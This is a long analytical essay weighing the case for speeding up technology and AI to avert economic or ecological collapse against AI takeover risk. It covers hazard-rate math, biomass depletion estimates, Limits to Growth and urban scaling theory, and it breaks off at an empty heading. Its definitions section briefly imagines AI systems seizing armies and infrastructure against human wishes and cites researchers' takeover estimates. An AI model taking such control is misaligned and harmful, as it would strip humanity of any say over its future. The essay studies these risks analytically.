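# Economic Collapse, AI Takeover and the Case for Accelerating Technology

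## The two dangers and the argument for speeding up

People disagree about whether humanity should speed up or slow down the development of technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI). Some fear that progress will come too slowly to prevent an ecological or economic collapse. Others fear that AI developed too quickly will escape human control or kill everyone. Which side is right depends on how likely each catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and how a change of pace would affect it.

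Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, has recently supported both sides. In February 2026 he said that the United States was certain to go bankrupt without AI and robots, as Ma (2026) reported in *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is '1,000% going to go bankrupt'*. In September he agreed with Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, that AI development should slow down, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. By October he had returned to his argument about the debt, as Stan (2026) reports in *Musk tells Isaacson only AI and robots can fix US debt*. These positions can be consistent, since AI could be necessary and still dangerous to rush. But anyone who holds both should explain how long the debt can wait and how much safer a delay would make AI.

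Other prominent people also fear rapid AI development. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, and Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In lectures included in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Another researcher, Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI leads to everyone's death. Christiano is estimating a loss of control at one particular pace of development and Irving is estimating extinction, so their figures are not directly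 comparable with each other or with a forecast of national bankruptcy.

### What the words mean

Extinction, the simplest term, means that no human beings are left. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves adds two refinements in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). Humanity will die out eventually, at the latest with the heat death of the universe, so the worry is about early extinction. And if *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into another species, the disappearance of the old one would not be a disaster in itself.

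An existential catastrophe is a wider category. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, define it as immediate human extinction or a similarly complete and permanent loss of welfare. Greaves lists cases in which people survive. In one, advanced technology lets a totalitarian regime rule the whole world for good, and most future people live badly. In another, climate change permanently and massively cuts the number of people the Earth can support. For Greaves, the loss of a large fraction of the future's value may be enough, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner require a loss about as complete as extinction. If climate change left the Earth able to support only a tenth of today's population, in reasonable comfort, forever, that would plausibly be an existential catastrophe by Greaves's definition but not by Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. Their stricter definition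 is more useful for weighing collapse against AI, because it excludes very bad but survivable outcomes.

An economic collapse is a deep, lasting fall in production and trade. Russia went through one in the 1990s. Output fell by roughly 40% and did not recover until the mid-2000s, yet the country kept its government, its cities and its power grid.

In a civilizational collapse, states, industry and large-scale cooperation break down across the whole world. Whether this is also an existential catastrophe depends on whether civilization recovers. Greaves describes a nuclear war or pandemic after which a much smaller population lives at subsistence level and advanced civilization never returns. If the survivors instead rebuilt within a thousand years, the same war, with the same number of dead, would probably not qualify. Some writers use "civilizational collapse" more narrowly. In *Democratising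 Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) interpret the philosopher Toby Ord as using it to mean a permanent return to life without agriculture.

AI takeover means that AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not anyone dies. AI systems that seized the world's armies and infrastructure but left people alive, with no further say in anything, would have taken over without causing extinction. Extinction can also happen without a takeover, for example if a terrorist group used an obedient AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone. Greaves allows that even a takeover ending in human extinction might not be an existential catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. Many people would reject that verdict, and their disagreement leads to a more general objection to the concept of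 existential catastrophe.

### The objection to counting lost value

Cremer and Kemp object that the usual definitions of existential risk measure the loss of future value, which nobody can do without first deciding what is valuable. They find three commitments that few people share in the early definitions by the philosopher Nick Bostrom: transhumanism, which sees value in moving beyond present human biology; total utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being; and strong longtermism, which in some situations gives the far future priority over the present. Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity never reaches "technological maturity", even if progress merely plateaus. Cremer and Kemp point out that this puts a nuclear war that soon kills everyone in the same category as a billion years of sustainable, fairly shared life with little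 new technology.

Appealing to humanity's "potential" does not remove the difficulty, because people disagree about what that potential is. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), contrasts the transhumanist, for whom potential means something like becoming posthuman, with the anarcho-primitivist, who might say that life will reach its potential once people go back to hunting and gathering.

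The objection is important to a dispute about the pace of progress. Cremer and Kemp observe that transhumanists see slower progress as a risk, while other people see the risk in faster progress. If a permanent plateau is an existential catastrophe by definition, then anyone who permanently holds AI back has caused one, and the case for speed is partly made before anyone has looked at trends or debt figures.

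They propose studying the likelihood of extinction and other global catastrophes separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *existential risk is badly named and leads to narrow focus*, makes a similar distinction. It argues that most ethical views give priority to preventing extinction, but that they differ on how much priority to give "stagnation risks". Greaves's survey complicates this a little, because even the badness of extinction is open to dispute. Some theories of population ethics have trouble explaining what is bad about people never being born, others put preventing suffering far above creating happiness, and some writers think other animals would be better off without humans. Still, whether extinction has happened is a question of fact, so people can estimate its probability while disagreeing about the ethics.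 The stricter definition of existential catastrophe keeps most of that advantage, because although it refers to welfare, it excludes a technological plateau on which people live decent lives.

### The hazard rate and the chance of survival

Comparing a slow danger with a sudden one takes a common measure. The hazard rate, written δ (delta), is the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened so far. Let S(t) be the probability that civilization survives until time t. During a short interval dt, the chance of having survived up to then and failing within the interval is δ × S × dt. So S falls at the rate dS/dt = −δS, and since S equals 1 today, the solution is

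S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds)

The integral adds up the hazard from now until t. Taken over all future time, it gives what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call cumulative risk.

If civilization faces a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the hazard over a century adds up to 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, and the chance of surviving the century is exp(−0.1), or roughly 90%. At the same rate, the chance of lasting a thousand years is about 37%, and the chance of lasting ten thousand is below one in 20,000. With any constant hazard rate, however small, the chance of survival eventually approaches zero.

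If the rate is instead 0.1% a year in the first century and halves in each century after that, the hazard adds up to 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which never exceeds 0.2. The chance of never suffering such a catastrophe is then exp(−0.2), or about 82%. Long-term survival therefore depends on the hazard falling toward zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. The "time of perils" hypothesis is that the hazard is high now but will become very low if humanity gets through the present period.

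The chance of survival depends only on the total of the yearly risks. Ten years at 1% a year and a century at 0.1% a year both add up to 0.1, so they lower that chance equally. Economic collapse has no term of its own in the formula, so a debt crisis matters only through its effect on δ, for instance by making war between nuclear powers more likely.

### Dangers of waiting and dangers of moving

A state risk is a hazard that lasts as long as a certain condition lasts. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction between state and step risks to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. An asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could happen. Living with nuclear weapons is a state risk too. We can reduce such a risk by leaving the dangerous condition sooner or by making it less dangerous in the meantime.

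A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, comes from taking a step, such as deploying a new kind of AI. The size of the risk does not generally depend on how long the step takes, so according to the EA Forum entry there is no default reason to hurry or to wait. Delay helps if people use the time to prepare, but otherwise it may achieve nothing. The entry also argues that most existential risk comes from transitions, because human-made risks far outweigh natural ones and are mostly transition risks. That inference seems too quick, since nuclear arsenals are human-made and threaten people for as long as they exist. Advanced AI could be dangerous both when it arrives and afterwards.

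To see how the two kinds of risk trade off, suppose the world faces a state risk of 0.1% a year until it takes a step that ends the danger, and the step itself carries a 5% risk. Waiting a century before taking the step gives a survival chance of 0.905 × 0.95, or about 86%. Taking it after fifty years roughly halves the accumulated state risk, which raises the survival chance to about 90% if acting sooner doesn't make the step more dangerous. If acting sooner raises the risk of the step above roughly 9.6%, the survival chance is lower than if the world had waited the full century.

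Slower progress also differs from stagnation, a lasting halt. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to relive the nuclear standoffs and the hazards of biotechnology, and after enough repetitions a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable. Their example is an argument against stopping forever at a dangerous level of technology, but a much weaker one against taking an extra decade over one step.

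It also matters which technologies speed up. A general acceleration brings all technologies sooner in the same order, including both the ability to engineer pathogens and the vaccines against them, while a selective acceleration changes the order. Trammell and Aschenbrenner grant that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well do more against pandemics than speeding up or slowing down all research. However, the model in the 2025 version of their paper concerns the overall growth rate, and its results typically support a positive one. AI is hard to classify as either kind of acceleration. Building it sooner while everything else stays on schedule is selective, but an AI that does research could bring many other technologies forward, and not necessarily the safe ones first.

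### The escape argument in four premises

The claim that faster technology is needed to avoid a collapse that is otherwise coming can be called the escape argument. Its advocates seldom set it out in steps, but it needs four premises:

1. On its present course, civilization is heading for collapse.
2. Technology can prevent that collapse.
3. The technology will arrive in time only if people hurry it.
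4. Hurrying adds less risk than it removes.

Long-run data on ecosystems, public finances, population and innovation are relevant to whether a collapse is coming. A worsening trend is not enough to predict one, because people may respond before it happens. A forecast also has to include the technological progress that would occur on the present course. And it has to specify the kind of collapse, because evidence that a government will default is not evidence that civilization will break down.

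Evidence that technology is the remedy should show which invention removes which cause, at what scale, and whether the obstacle is really a lack of knowledge. If people already know how to solve a problem but cannot agree to do it, a new invention may change little, though it could help a great deal if it makes the solution so cheap that they no longer need to agree. Advocates who say that *only* technology will work must also rule out the other remedies.

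The premise about timing depends on when the collapse would come and when the technology would be ready, both at the normal pace and if hurried. Suppose the technology would be ready in 2045 at the normal pace and in 2038 if hurried. Hurrying averts the collapse only if the collapse would otherwise come between those years. A collapse in 2035 would come too early for either schedule, and by 2060 the technology would have been in use for years without any special effort. The premise therefore requires forecasts of both the collapse and the technology, including the time it takes to put an invention to work. Because these forecasts are uncertain, the premise has to be judged by the probability that the collapse would come after the hurried date but before the normal one.

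The last premise requires measuring both dangers in the same unit. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a civilizational collapse has a 20% chance of happening, that hurrying would halve that chance, and that one such collapse in ten would be an existential catastrophe. Hurrying then removes 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or one percentage point, of existential risk. It improves the odds of survival only if it adds less than one point of risk through AI and everything else it speeds up. If every collapse were an existential catastrophe, that limit would be ten points. Hurrying also prevents economic damage, which is a separate benefit, and whether that benefit can justify extra risk of extinction is both an ethical and an empirical question.

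On the AI side, the premise depends on how much the risk changes with speed. Christiano's coin-flip estimate applies to development at full speed, and he thinks the risk would stay exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. The difference between those two levels of risk is harder to estimate than either level. The two dangers may also be connected. *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023), a commentary published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argues that the main risk from AI is social upheaval and possible state collapse when economic change comes too fast for institutions to absorb. If that is right, speeding up could cause the kind of collapse it was supposed to prevent, and the calculation would need to include that added risk.

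## Loss of living biomass as a reason to speed up

An ecological version of the escape argument holds that people are using up the forests and other living things that civilization depends on, so they need better technology before too little is left. In *Human domination of the biosphere* (2015), the engineers John Schramski and David Gattie and the ecologist James Brown described this depletion by comparing the Earth to a battery that the sun charges slowly and people drain quickly.

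### The Earth as a battery

Schramski and colleagues compare the Earth to a battery that plants charge by turning sunlight into chemical energy. Some of that energy stays in living tissue, mostly in the wood of forests, and some ended up underground as coal, oil and gas. When people burn wood or oil, or clear a forest for farmland, the stored energy turns into heat and eventually escapes into space. Schramski and colleagues worry most about living biomass, the total mass of living things, because nothing can replace it. All our food comes from it, and it helps regulate the climate.

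They estimate that the carbon held in living biomass has fallen by 45% over the past 2,000 years, from about 1,000 billion tonnes to about 550 billion. At 35 billion joules per tonne of carbon, that is a drop from 35 to about 19 zettajoules (1 zettajoule is 10²¹ joules). They put the current net loss at about 1.5 billion tonnes of carbon a year, mainly from deforestation and other changes in land use.

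To relate this store to human needs, they define a ratio called Ω (omega):

Ω = P / (B × N)

Ω is the number of years the world's plants could feed everyone if people could eat all of them and nothing grew back. It equals P/(BN), where P is the energy stored in plants, B is the food energy one person needs in a year, and N is the number of people. For the year 2000, P was 19.3 × 10²¹ joules, B was 3.06 × 10⁹ joules (about 2,000 kilocalories a day) and N was 6.13 billion, which gives an Ω of 1,029 years. This is 98.5% lower than in the year 0, when Ω was about 67,000 years.

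Most of that fall comes from population growth. The figure for the year 0 implies a population of about 170 million, so population grew 36-fold while the energy stored in plants fell by a little less than half. If plants had kept all 35 zettajoules, Ω would still have fallen 97%, to about 1,870 years. A steep decline in Ω is therefore poor evidence of a steep decline in vegetation.

Ω is also not a countdown, because plants grow back. By the same paper's figures, photosynthesis stores about 2 zettajoules a year, roughly a hundred times what humanity needs as food. People can't eat most of that, and modern farming uses a lot of fossil energy on top of what the crops capture. But the stock of living biomass can last indefinitely if people use it slowly enough for it to regrow. Schramski accepts that Ω is not a forecast. He told the University of Georgia's magazine, in *Earth's battery running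 low*, that the trend matters more than any particular value, and the paper doesn't try to extrapolate it.

The paper claims that there is no reason to expect a different trajectory in the near future, and that civilization is unsustainable unless the stock of plants stabilizes. It calls this logic indisputable because the laws of thermodynamics are absolute. Those laws do mean that a burned log won't turn back into wood on its own. But they don't determine whether people will keep clearing forests faster than forests regrow, or how much living biomass a civilization needs, which Schramski and colleagues acknowledge is unknown. So the argument depends on measurements of vegetation, which are better now than they were in 2015.

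### How much is gone, and whether it is still going

Later research supports a large loss in the past. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) combined hundreds of studies into a census of all life. Its total of about 550 billion tonnes of carbon matches the figure from Schramski and colleagues, but this is partly a coincidence, because they treated nearly all of their total as plants and the census also includes bacteria, fungi and all other organisms. The census puts plants alone at about 450 billion tonnes, give or take a factor of about 1.2. The two plant estimates differ by about a fifth because they used different methods, not because vegetation was lost in the three years between them.

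Erb, Kastner and colleagues (2018), in *Unexpectedly large impact of forest management and grazing on global vegetation biomass*, also arrived at 450 billion tonnes, by averaging seven maps. They then averaged six reconstructions of how much carbon vegetation would hold in today's climate if nobody used the land. The result was 916 billion tonnes, so land use roughly halves the stock. Clearing and converting land accounts for a little over half of the difference. The rest comes from logging and grazing on land that is still forest or natural grassland, so counting only deforestation misses much of the loss.

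Erb and colleagues think that the carbon actually released is probably less than this difference, because a forest that people cut down long ago might otherwise have grown denser as conditions improved. The comparison would then attribute to land use both the carbon that the forest once held and the carbon that it would have gained. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo report that plant biomass has roughly halved since civilization began, but they rely partly on a similar comparison, so their figure is not a fully independent check.

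Other estimates are lower. *Integrated global assessment of the natural forest carbon potential*, a study of trees alone, estimates that living trees hold 367 to 394 billion tonnes of carbon, against about 600 billion without human influence, a shortfall of somewhat more than a third. Ganzenmüller, Obermeier and colleagues (2025), in *Humans have depleted global terrestrial carbon stocks by a quarter*, put the shortfall in vegetation and soils together at 344 billion tonnes, or 24%. The percentage is smaller partly because soils hold so much carbon. But 344 billion is also well below the 447 billion that Erb and colleagues found for vegetation alone, so estimates of the human impact differ by a hundred billion tonnes or more.

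Erb and colleagues add two findings that don't fit the comparison with a battery running flat. A substantial part of the loss, between 115 and 425 billion tonnes, dates from before the industrial era. Land use has also halved the stock of biomass while cutting the yearly growth of plants by only about 10%, so carbon now spends about half as long in vegetation before harvest, fire or decay removes it.

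The 2015 diagnosis does not match measurements of the recent trend. Bar-On, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recent gains in global terrestrial carbon stocks*, used satellite surveys and field data to estimate that the land gained about 35 billion tonnes of carbon between 1992 and 2019, give or take 14 billion. Carbon in living biomass changed by about 1 billion tonnes, give or take 7 billion, so they detected no clear change. At the 2015 rate, a steady net loss of 1.5 billion tonnes a year, it would have fallen by about 40 billion. Schramski and colleagues drew that rate from research on the carbon that land-use change releases, and such estimates leave out much of the extra growth on land elsewhere.

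Most of the gain in land carbon went into soils, sediments and other nonliving stores. Some of it is there because of human activity, since rivers drop plant matter behind dams and people bury wood and paper in landfills. According to Caltech's *How the planet stores our excess carbon emissions*, carbon in such places remains there 10 to 100 times as long as carbon in plants. This helps the climate, but carbon buried in a landfill doesn't add to the food supply. Rising land carbon therefore doesn't show that living biomass is recovering.

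More recent figures also show the land taking up carbon overall. For 2025, *Global Carbon Budget 2026* puts the uptake at 3.6 billion tonnes of carbon, against 1.2 billion released by land-use change. But the uptake figure comes from vegetation models, and Bar-On, Li and colleagues found that such models wrongly put most of the gain in living plants. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization found that the world's forests still absorb more carbon than deforestation releases, according to Business Standard's *India among top 10 nations with largest forest carbon sinks* (2025). However, the margin shrank from 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to 0.8 billion within a decade. Forests in Europe and Asia are gaining carbon, while those in Africa and the Americas are losing it.

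At a loss of 1.5 billion tonnes a year, the 550 billion tonnes of living biomass would last about 370 years. If the total is holding steady, it would not run out at all. Even at the bottom of the range that Bar-On, Li and colleagues give, a loss of 6 billion tonnes in 27 years, the 450 billion tonnes now in plants would last some 2,000 years. None of these numbers is a good forecast, since societies would be in trouble long before the biomass ran out and ecosystems can change abruptly. A steady total over the past three decades also doesn't guarantee a steady total over the next three. Climate change is already weakening the natural uptake of carbon, and *Fossil Fuel CO2 Emissions Hit Record High in 2025* (Technology Networks, 2025) reports that this weakening accounts for 8% of the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1960.

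The total can also hide severe losses. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimate that the biomass of wild mammals has fallen to about a sixth of what it was before the great extinctions of large animals, while the biomass of all mammals has quadrupled because there are so many people and farm animals. Replacing a rainforest with a plantation could eliminate many species while reducing the stored carbon comparatively little. The carbon figures therefore can't refute the argument that vanishing species or failing soils will cause ecological collapse, but that argument needs its own evidence that civilization would break down, which the battery doesn't provide.

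### Overshoot and collapse in *The Limits to Growth*

Growth that approaches a limit might level off or end in a crash. *The Limits to Growth*, by Donella Meadows and colleagues (1972), gives the best-known account of why it might crash. They built a computer model called World3 that links population, industry, food, pollution and nonrenewable resources, and ran it to 2100. In their standard run, population and industrial output grow well past what the planet can support and then fall steeply during the twenty-first century.

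Two features of the model produce this result. Population and industry tend to grow exponentially, because more people have more children and more factories can build more factories. The effects of scarcity and pollution arrive only after growth has gone too far.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how industry can start to shrink. Suppose that new investment each year equals 8% of the existing stock of machines and buildings, while 5% of the stock wears out, so industry grows by 3% a year. As the best mines and oil fields run out, a growing share of the machines has to work on extracting resources, leaving fewer to produce new ones. Once that share reaches 37.5%, investment falls to 5% and growth stops. At 50%, investment is 4%, and industry shrinks by 1% a year. The smaller industry still has to extract resources from ever poorer deposits, which takes a larger share of its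 machines and reinforces the decline. In World3, farming declines too, because it depends on fertilizer and machinery from industry. Population keeps rising for a while because so many people are young, and then falls as food and health care deteriorate.

Doubling the initial resources in the model doesn't prevent the collapse, because industry grows for longer and pollution then ruins food production. One invention may therefore not be enough, since removing one limit can let growth continue until it reaches another.

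*Update to limits to growth* (Gaya Herrington, 2021) compared the model's scenarios with observed data and found that two matched most closely. In one, resources are twice as plentiful as in the standard run and pollution causes a collapse. In the other, rapid technological progress limits the damage, and output declines without a full collapse. Growth stops within a decade or so in both, and they had not yet diverged enough to tell which fit the data better. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Arjuna Nebel and colleagues, 2023) adjusted the model's parameters to fit recent data. The peaks became higher and moved a few years later, but the model still showed overshoot and collapse.

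These results deserve some attention, but they test the model mainly on the growth phase, which many models can fit. World3 is distinctive for its prediction of what happens after the peak, and data from before the peak cannot confirm that prediction. The model also lumps all nonrenewable resources together and has no prices, so it can only roughly represent how people switch to substitutes when something becomes expensive.

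Herrington's technology scenario assumes that technology will sharply reduce pollution and the use of resources. Supporters of acceleration could cite it as evidence that faster innovation can turn a collapse into a mild decline. The scenario shows how much such progress would help if it happened, but doesn't show whether AI or anything else will produce that progress.

### From the diagnosis to the remedy

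Schramski and colleagues call for people to stop depleting living biomass and bring plant growth back into balance with consumption. They do not conclude that people should speed up technology, and they describe the energy imbalance as a direct consequence of technological innovation. They welcome solar power and other renewables as a way to reduce the harm, but warn that building these systems takes fossil fuels and may deplete biomass. Gattie told the university's magazine that people will need to be very innovative, but added that there is "no magic bullet". The commentary site Resilience, in *The Earth’s Battery Is Running Low*, took the paper as a call for drastic energy conservation.

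Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made the case for AI as the remedy at a conference in Washington in October 2024. He said the world would miss its climate goals anyway because it isn't organized to meet them, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back. AI might succeed where treaties have failed by making clean options cheap, but Schmidt gave no estimate of the odds.

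The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that wide adoption of existing AI applications could cut emissions in 2035 by the equivalent of about 5% of energy-related emissions, but warned that nothing currently ensures such adoption. Nicholas Stern, Mattia Romani and colleagues were more optimistic in *Green and intelligent* (2025), estimating that AI could save 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year by 2035 in electricity, road vehicles, and meat and dairy. It would do so by, for instance, increasing the output of wind and solar plants and improving meat substitutes.

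Those savings would be large, but well short of what is needed. According to *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026), the United Nations calculates that emissions must fall 45% below their 2025 level by 2035 for warming to return to 1.5 °C by the end of the century, while countries' existing plans would achieve at most 15%. World emissions are close to 58 billion tonnes a year, so the missing 30 percentage points amount to about 17 billion tonnes. Even if those plans include none of the savings from AI, the savings would close only a fifth to a third of the gap. AI's own energy use would reduce that share somewhat.

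Cutting emissions also does not necessarily preserve living biomass. The most promising way for AI to help preserve biomass is through food. Ganzenmüller and colleagues identify the expansion of pasture and cropland as major causes of the carbon shortfall, so if AI helped to make a meat substitute that people preferred to beef, a great deal of grazing land could return to forest. This would meet the requirement that a specific invention remove a specific cause of the loss. The result would still depend on what people choose to eat and on whether landowners let the trees grow back.

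The philosopher Kent Peacock (2017) rejects the bet on AI altogether. In *Energy, Complexity, and the Singularity*, he argues that people who expect an explosion of machine intelligence underestimate how much technology depends on a healthy biosphere, and that we cannot rely on hypothetical advances in AI to get us out of the ecological bottleneck. He would rather foster human ingenuity, which has solved problems of survival before. AI has advanced a great deal since he wrote, so his objection that its advances are hypothetical is weaker now. But his point about dependence still matters for timing, because a society in the middle of an ecological breakdown may not be able to keep chip factories and power plants running. The technology would therefore have to arrive before the worst of the damage.

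The physicist Tom Murphy goes further and argues that more technology would make things worse. In Do the Math's *Unsustainable Goose Chases*, he compares switching to clean energy with swapping a gasoline chainsaw for an electric one while sawing off the branch you are standing on. In his view, ecological decline comes from what people do with abundant energy, whatever its source. He counted the extinctions in a long Wikipedia list and found that the rate rose from about 35 a century between 1600 and 1800 to 385 a century between 1950 and 1990. Only three of the listed causes might involve modern climate change. Solar panels would not have stopped the others, such as hunting, deforestation and invasive species.

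Better records probably explain some of that increase, and Murphy grants that his list is incomplete. He is right that cheap clean energy doesn't protect a forest by itself. But his claim that any industrial society of billions must keep wrecking the living world is too strong. World energy use rose a great deal between 1992 and 2019, while living biomass stayed roughly level. Europe's forests are absorbing carbon even though Europe is rich and heavily industrialized. Murphy could reply that rich countries move the damage elsewhere by importing wood and food, and the losses in Africa and the Americas are consistent with that. Technology seems to spare or consume land depending on what it makes cheaper. A higher-yielding crop lets farmers feed the same number of people from fewer fields, but it can also make clearing new fields profitable.

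Some of the most useful remedies need no new invention. Julia Pongratz, a geographer who works on the carbon budget, told Technology Networks that falling land-use emissions show environmental policies can succeed, and pointed to lower deforestation in the Amazon. She told the German press that new methods of removing carbon dioxide from the air offset only about 30 minutes' worth of the world's fossil emissions a year. That could change if AI made those methods much cheaper. For now, a government that wants to keep carbon in its forests can do more by enforcing a logging ban than by waiting for technology to capture the carbon later.

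Even the optimistic estimates offer limited support for speeding up AI itself. The Energy Agency's figure covers applications that already exist, and the agency identifies adoption as the obstacle. Grid operators could install better forecasting software, and food companies could use current models to search for new proteins, without anyone building a more powerful general AI sooner. The estimates for 2035 don't show what more advanced systems would add, and the measurements of living biomass don't establish a date by which anyone would need such systems.

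## Innovation that must keep accelerating, and falling population

An economy can need a steady supply of inventions even if its forests and mines don't run out. Some physicists who study cities argue that a growing society must innovate faster and faster or collapse. The economist Charles Jones argues that a shrinking population will produce too few ideas to keep living standards rising. Either theory could be used to support the escape argument, but Jones's predicts stagnation rather than collapse.

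### Why growing cities might need faster innovation

Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, compared cities of different sizes in the United States, China and Europe. They found that many features of a city follow a power law in its population N:

Y = Y₀N^β

Y is the city's total of something, such as wages or patents, and Y₀ is a constant. If the exponent β is 1, a city with twice the people has twice the total. If β is 1.15, it has about 2.22 times the total, or 11% more per person. These are some of the exponents they measured:

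| Quantity | Place and year | β |
|---|---|---|
| Private research jobs | US, 2002 | 1.34 |
| New patents | US, 2001 | 1.27 |
| Economic output | EU, 1999–2003 | 1.26 |
| Economic output | China, 2002 | 1.15 |
| Total wages | US, 2002 | 1.12 |
| New AIDS cases | US, 2002–2003 | 1.23 |
| Serious crimes | US, 2003 | 1.16 |
| Housing | US, 1990 | 1.00 |
| Road surface | Germany, 2002 | 0.83 |
| Gasoline stations | US, 2001 | 0.77 |

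Larger cities need less road per person because people share it. They also produce more wealth, inventions, crime and disease per person, which Bettencourt and colleagues attribute to more frequent contact between people. Pedestrians walk slightly faster in larger cities.

To turn this pattern into a theory of growth, Bettencourt and colleagues treat Y as the resources a city produces in a year. The city spends R a year on the upkeep of each person and a one-time amount E on each person it adds. So Y = RN + E(dN/dt), which rearranges to

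dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

The left side is the number of people the city gains each year. The first term on the right is the number it could add if it needed no upkeep, and the second subtracts the growth it loses to upkeep.

When β is below 1, output per person falls as the city grows, until it only just covers upkeep and the population levels off. When β is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When β is above 1, output per person rises with size, so the percentage growth rate keeps rising too. If we ignore upkeep, which takes a smaller share of output as the city gets richer, a β of 1.15 makes each doubling of the population take about 90% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 10 years, the next takes 9, the one after that 8.1, and so on. All the doublings, however many there are, fit into about 101 years, so the population would become infinite on a finite date. Mathematicians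 call this a finite-time singularity. With upkeep included, and starting from a population N₀, it arrives after

t = −E / ((β − 1)R) × ln(1 − (R/Y₀)N₀^(1−β))

A real city runs short of resources before it gets that far. Suppose a city produces 25% more than it needs for upkeep and a shortage then cuts its output by 30%. Output now covers only 87.5% of upkeep, so the population starts to shrink. Since β is above 1, the smaller city produces even less per person, which widens the gap and speeds up the decline. If β were below 1, a smaller population would produce more per person and the decline would eventually stop. When β is above 1, a city grows without limit if its population is above (R/Y₀)^(1/(β−1)) and shrinks toward nothing if it is below.

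A major innovation can prevent the collapse by changing the constants, for example by providing cheaper energy. Growth then starts again, but from a larger population that is already growing quickly. For a large city, the time to the next singularity is roughly proportional to 1/N₀^(β−1), so it gets shorter as the population rises, and each innovation has to come sooner after the last. Bettencourt and colleagues found that New York's growth came in successively shorter bursts that fit this pattern. One of them, the physicist Geoffrey West, popularized the idea in his book *Scale* (2017), where he compared innovation to jumping from one accelerating treadmill to another that accelerates faster.

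How soon the next innovation has to arrive is very uncertain. Bettencourt and colleagues estimate about 50 years for a city of a million people, assuming E/R is 20 years, roughly the time a person needs to become productive. The 50-year estimate corresponds to a β of about 1.1, which would give a city of ten million about 40 years. At a β of 1.2, also within the measured range, the same formula gives the city of a million only about six years.

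The claim that the intervals must shrink also assumes that the constants stay roughly the same, but an innovation counts as a reset only because it changes them. Suppose a new technology doubled E by making young people spend longer in education. The next interval would be twice as long, which at a β of 1.15 would cancel the effect of a hundredfold rise in population. In the model, the need for innovation can therefore accelerate, but it does not have to.

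### Whether a civilization grows like a city

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, extend the city equation to an entire planet. They suggest that the internet is turning the world into one global city with a β above 1. Crises would then come ever closer together until one arrived before the civilization could innovate its way out, an outcome they call asymptotic burnout. They offer this as a possible reason why we see no alien civilizations, but acknowledge there is no evidence for it yet. The argument holds only if the equation is right about cities, social contact is the reason β exceeds 1, and online contact has the same effect worldwide.

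Even the step from the measurements to the equation is doubtful. The exponents compare different cities at about the same time, but the equation describes one city over many years. New York may produce more per person than a small town partly because ambitious people move there, and the world as a whole cannot grow richer by attracting people from elsewhere. *Universities Scale Like Cities* reports that the measurements cover urban areas of about 100,000 to 10 million people, while the world has more than 8 billion. *A unified theory of urban living* (Bettencourt and West, 2010) says it is unclear whether the usual savings on infrastructure appear in cities that are developing extremely fast, as in China and India, where data were poor.

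The greatest difficulty for the theory is that world population no longer follows the curve. For most of history, population grew faster as it got larger, as the equation predicts, but its growth rate peaked in the 1960s. The average number of children per woman has fallen from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. In the equation, a richer society uses its surplus to add people, but real societies have tended to have fewer children as they got richer. Someone could defend the theory by applying it to energy use or economic output instead of population, but R and E describe what it takes to support and add people, so they would have to be redefined and measured again.

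Wong and Bartlett argue that with β between 1 and 2 the intervals between crises add up to infinity, so a civilization could in principle survive forever by meeting each crisis in time. This holds if the population grows by the same number of people between crises. If it doubles instead, a β of 1.15 makes the intervals add up to only about ten times the first one, so a civilization that began with a 50-year interval would run out of time after about 500 years. Physical limits would stop such growth long before then, so the main question is whether a society can stop growing without collapsing.

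Wong and Bartlett think humanity can change course deliberately, and they recommend giving up unlimited growth and aiming for stability. As examples, they cite the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the moratorium on whaling, and the reduction of the world's nuclear arsenal from over 70,000 warheads to under 14,000. They also suggest that AI systems interacting with one another could raise β, which would make the crises come faster. So even if the theory is right, it only weakly supports hurrying AI. An AI breakthrough might avert one crisis, but it would leave the world on the same accelerating path unless it also changed how growth works.

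### When solving problems becomes the burden

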